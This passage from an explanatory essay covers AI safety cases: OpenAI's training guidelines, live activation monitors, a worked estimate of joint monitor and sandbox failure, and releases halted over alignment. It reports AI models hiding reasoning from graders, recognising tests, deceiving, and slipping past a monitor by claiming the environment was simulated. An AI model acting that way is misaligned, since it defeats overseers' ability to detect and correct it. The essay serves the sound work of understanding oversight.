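In other safety-critical industries, a company may have to justify a system with more than test scores. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the engineering assistant might combine red-teaming results, evidence about the checker, and a description of who must approve a plan before anyone builds it.

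OpenAI moved towards this idea after a series of security incidents. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

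The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommended measures. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set limits beyond which work must stop. The automated graders that score a model during training should not be given its step-by-step reasoning, since the model may learn to hide reasoning that would lower its score. A live monitor should catch nearly all misaligned actions and be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a run that satisfied them would not show that the model was safe to deploy.

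The strength of a safety case depends on how its parts fail together. Suppose a model attempts a catastrophic action in one run in 1,000, a monitor misses 1% of attempts, and the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model runs) fails to contain 1% of those. If the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe in a run is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷.

Anthropic's review of its incidents gives a reason to doubt that independence. One type of monitor it tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. If a tenth of all attempts involved such reasoning and the monitor missed every one of them, it would miss about 11% of attempts instead of 1%, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about eleven times higher. In a test, Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably, but by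 then the company knew what to look for.

Monitoring of this kind also takes more compute than Anthropic's probe for forbidden text. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's system checks the model's activations at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. That may be soon enough to stop a long intrusion, but not a single irreversible action.

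OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it moved to outside customers. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains wider access. The company therefore has to rely more on its evidence for alignment at the same time as the model meets inputs that no earlier stage included.

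These reviews can stop a model whose failures are common enough to show up in tests. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on measures of deception and of staying within its authorised task, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The same post says OpenAI's guidelines might not be enough, but would be a great improvement if fully carried out.

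OpenAI has since proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases. Perplexity can help decide when a developer should give the public a safety case, but it is an average over ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could have very different rates of catastrophic failure.
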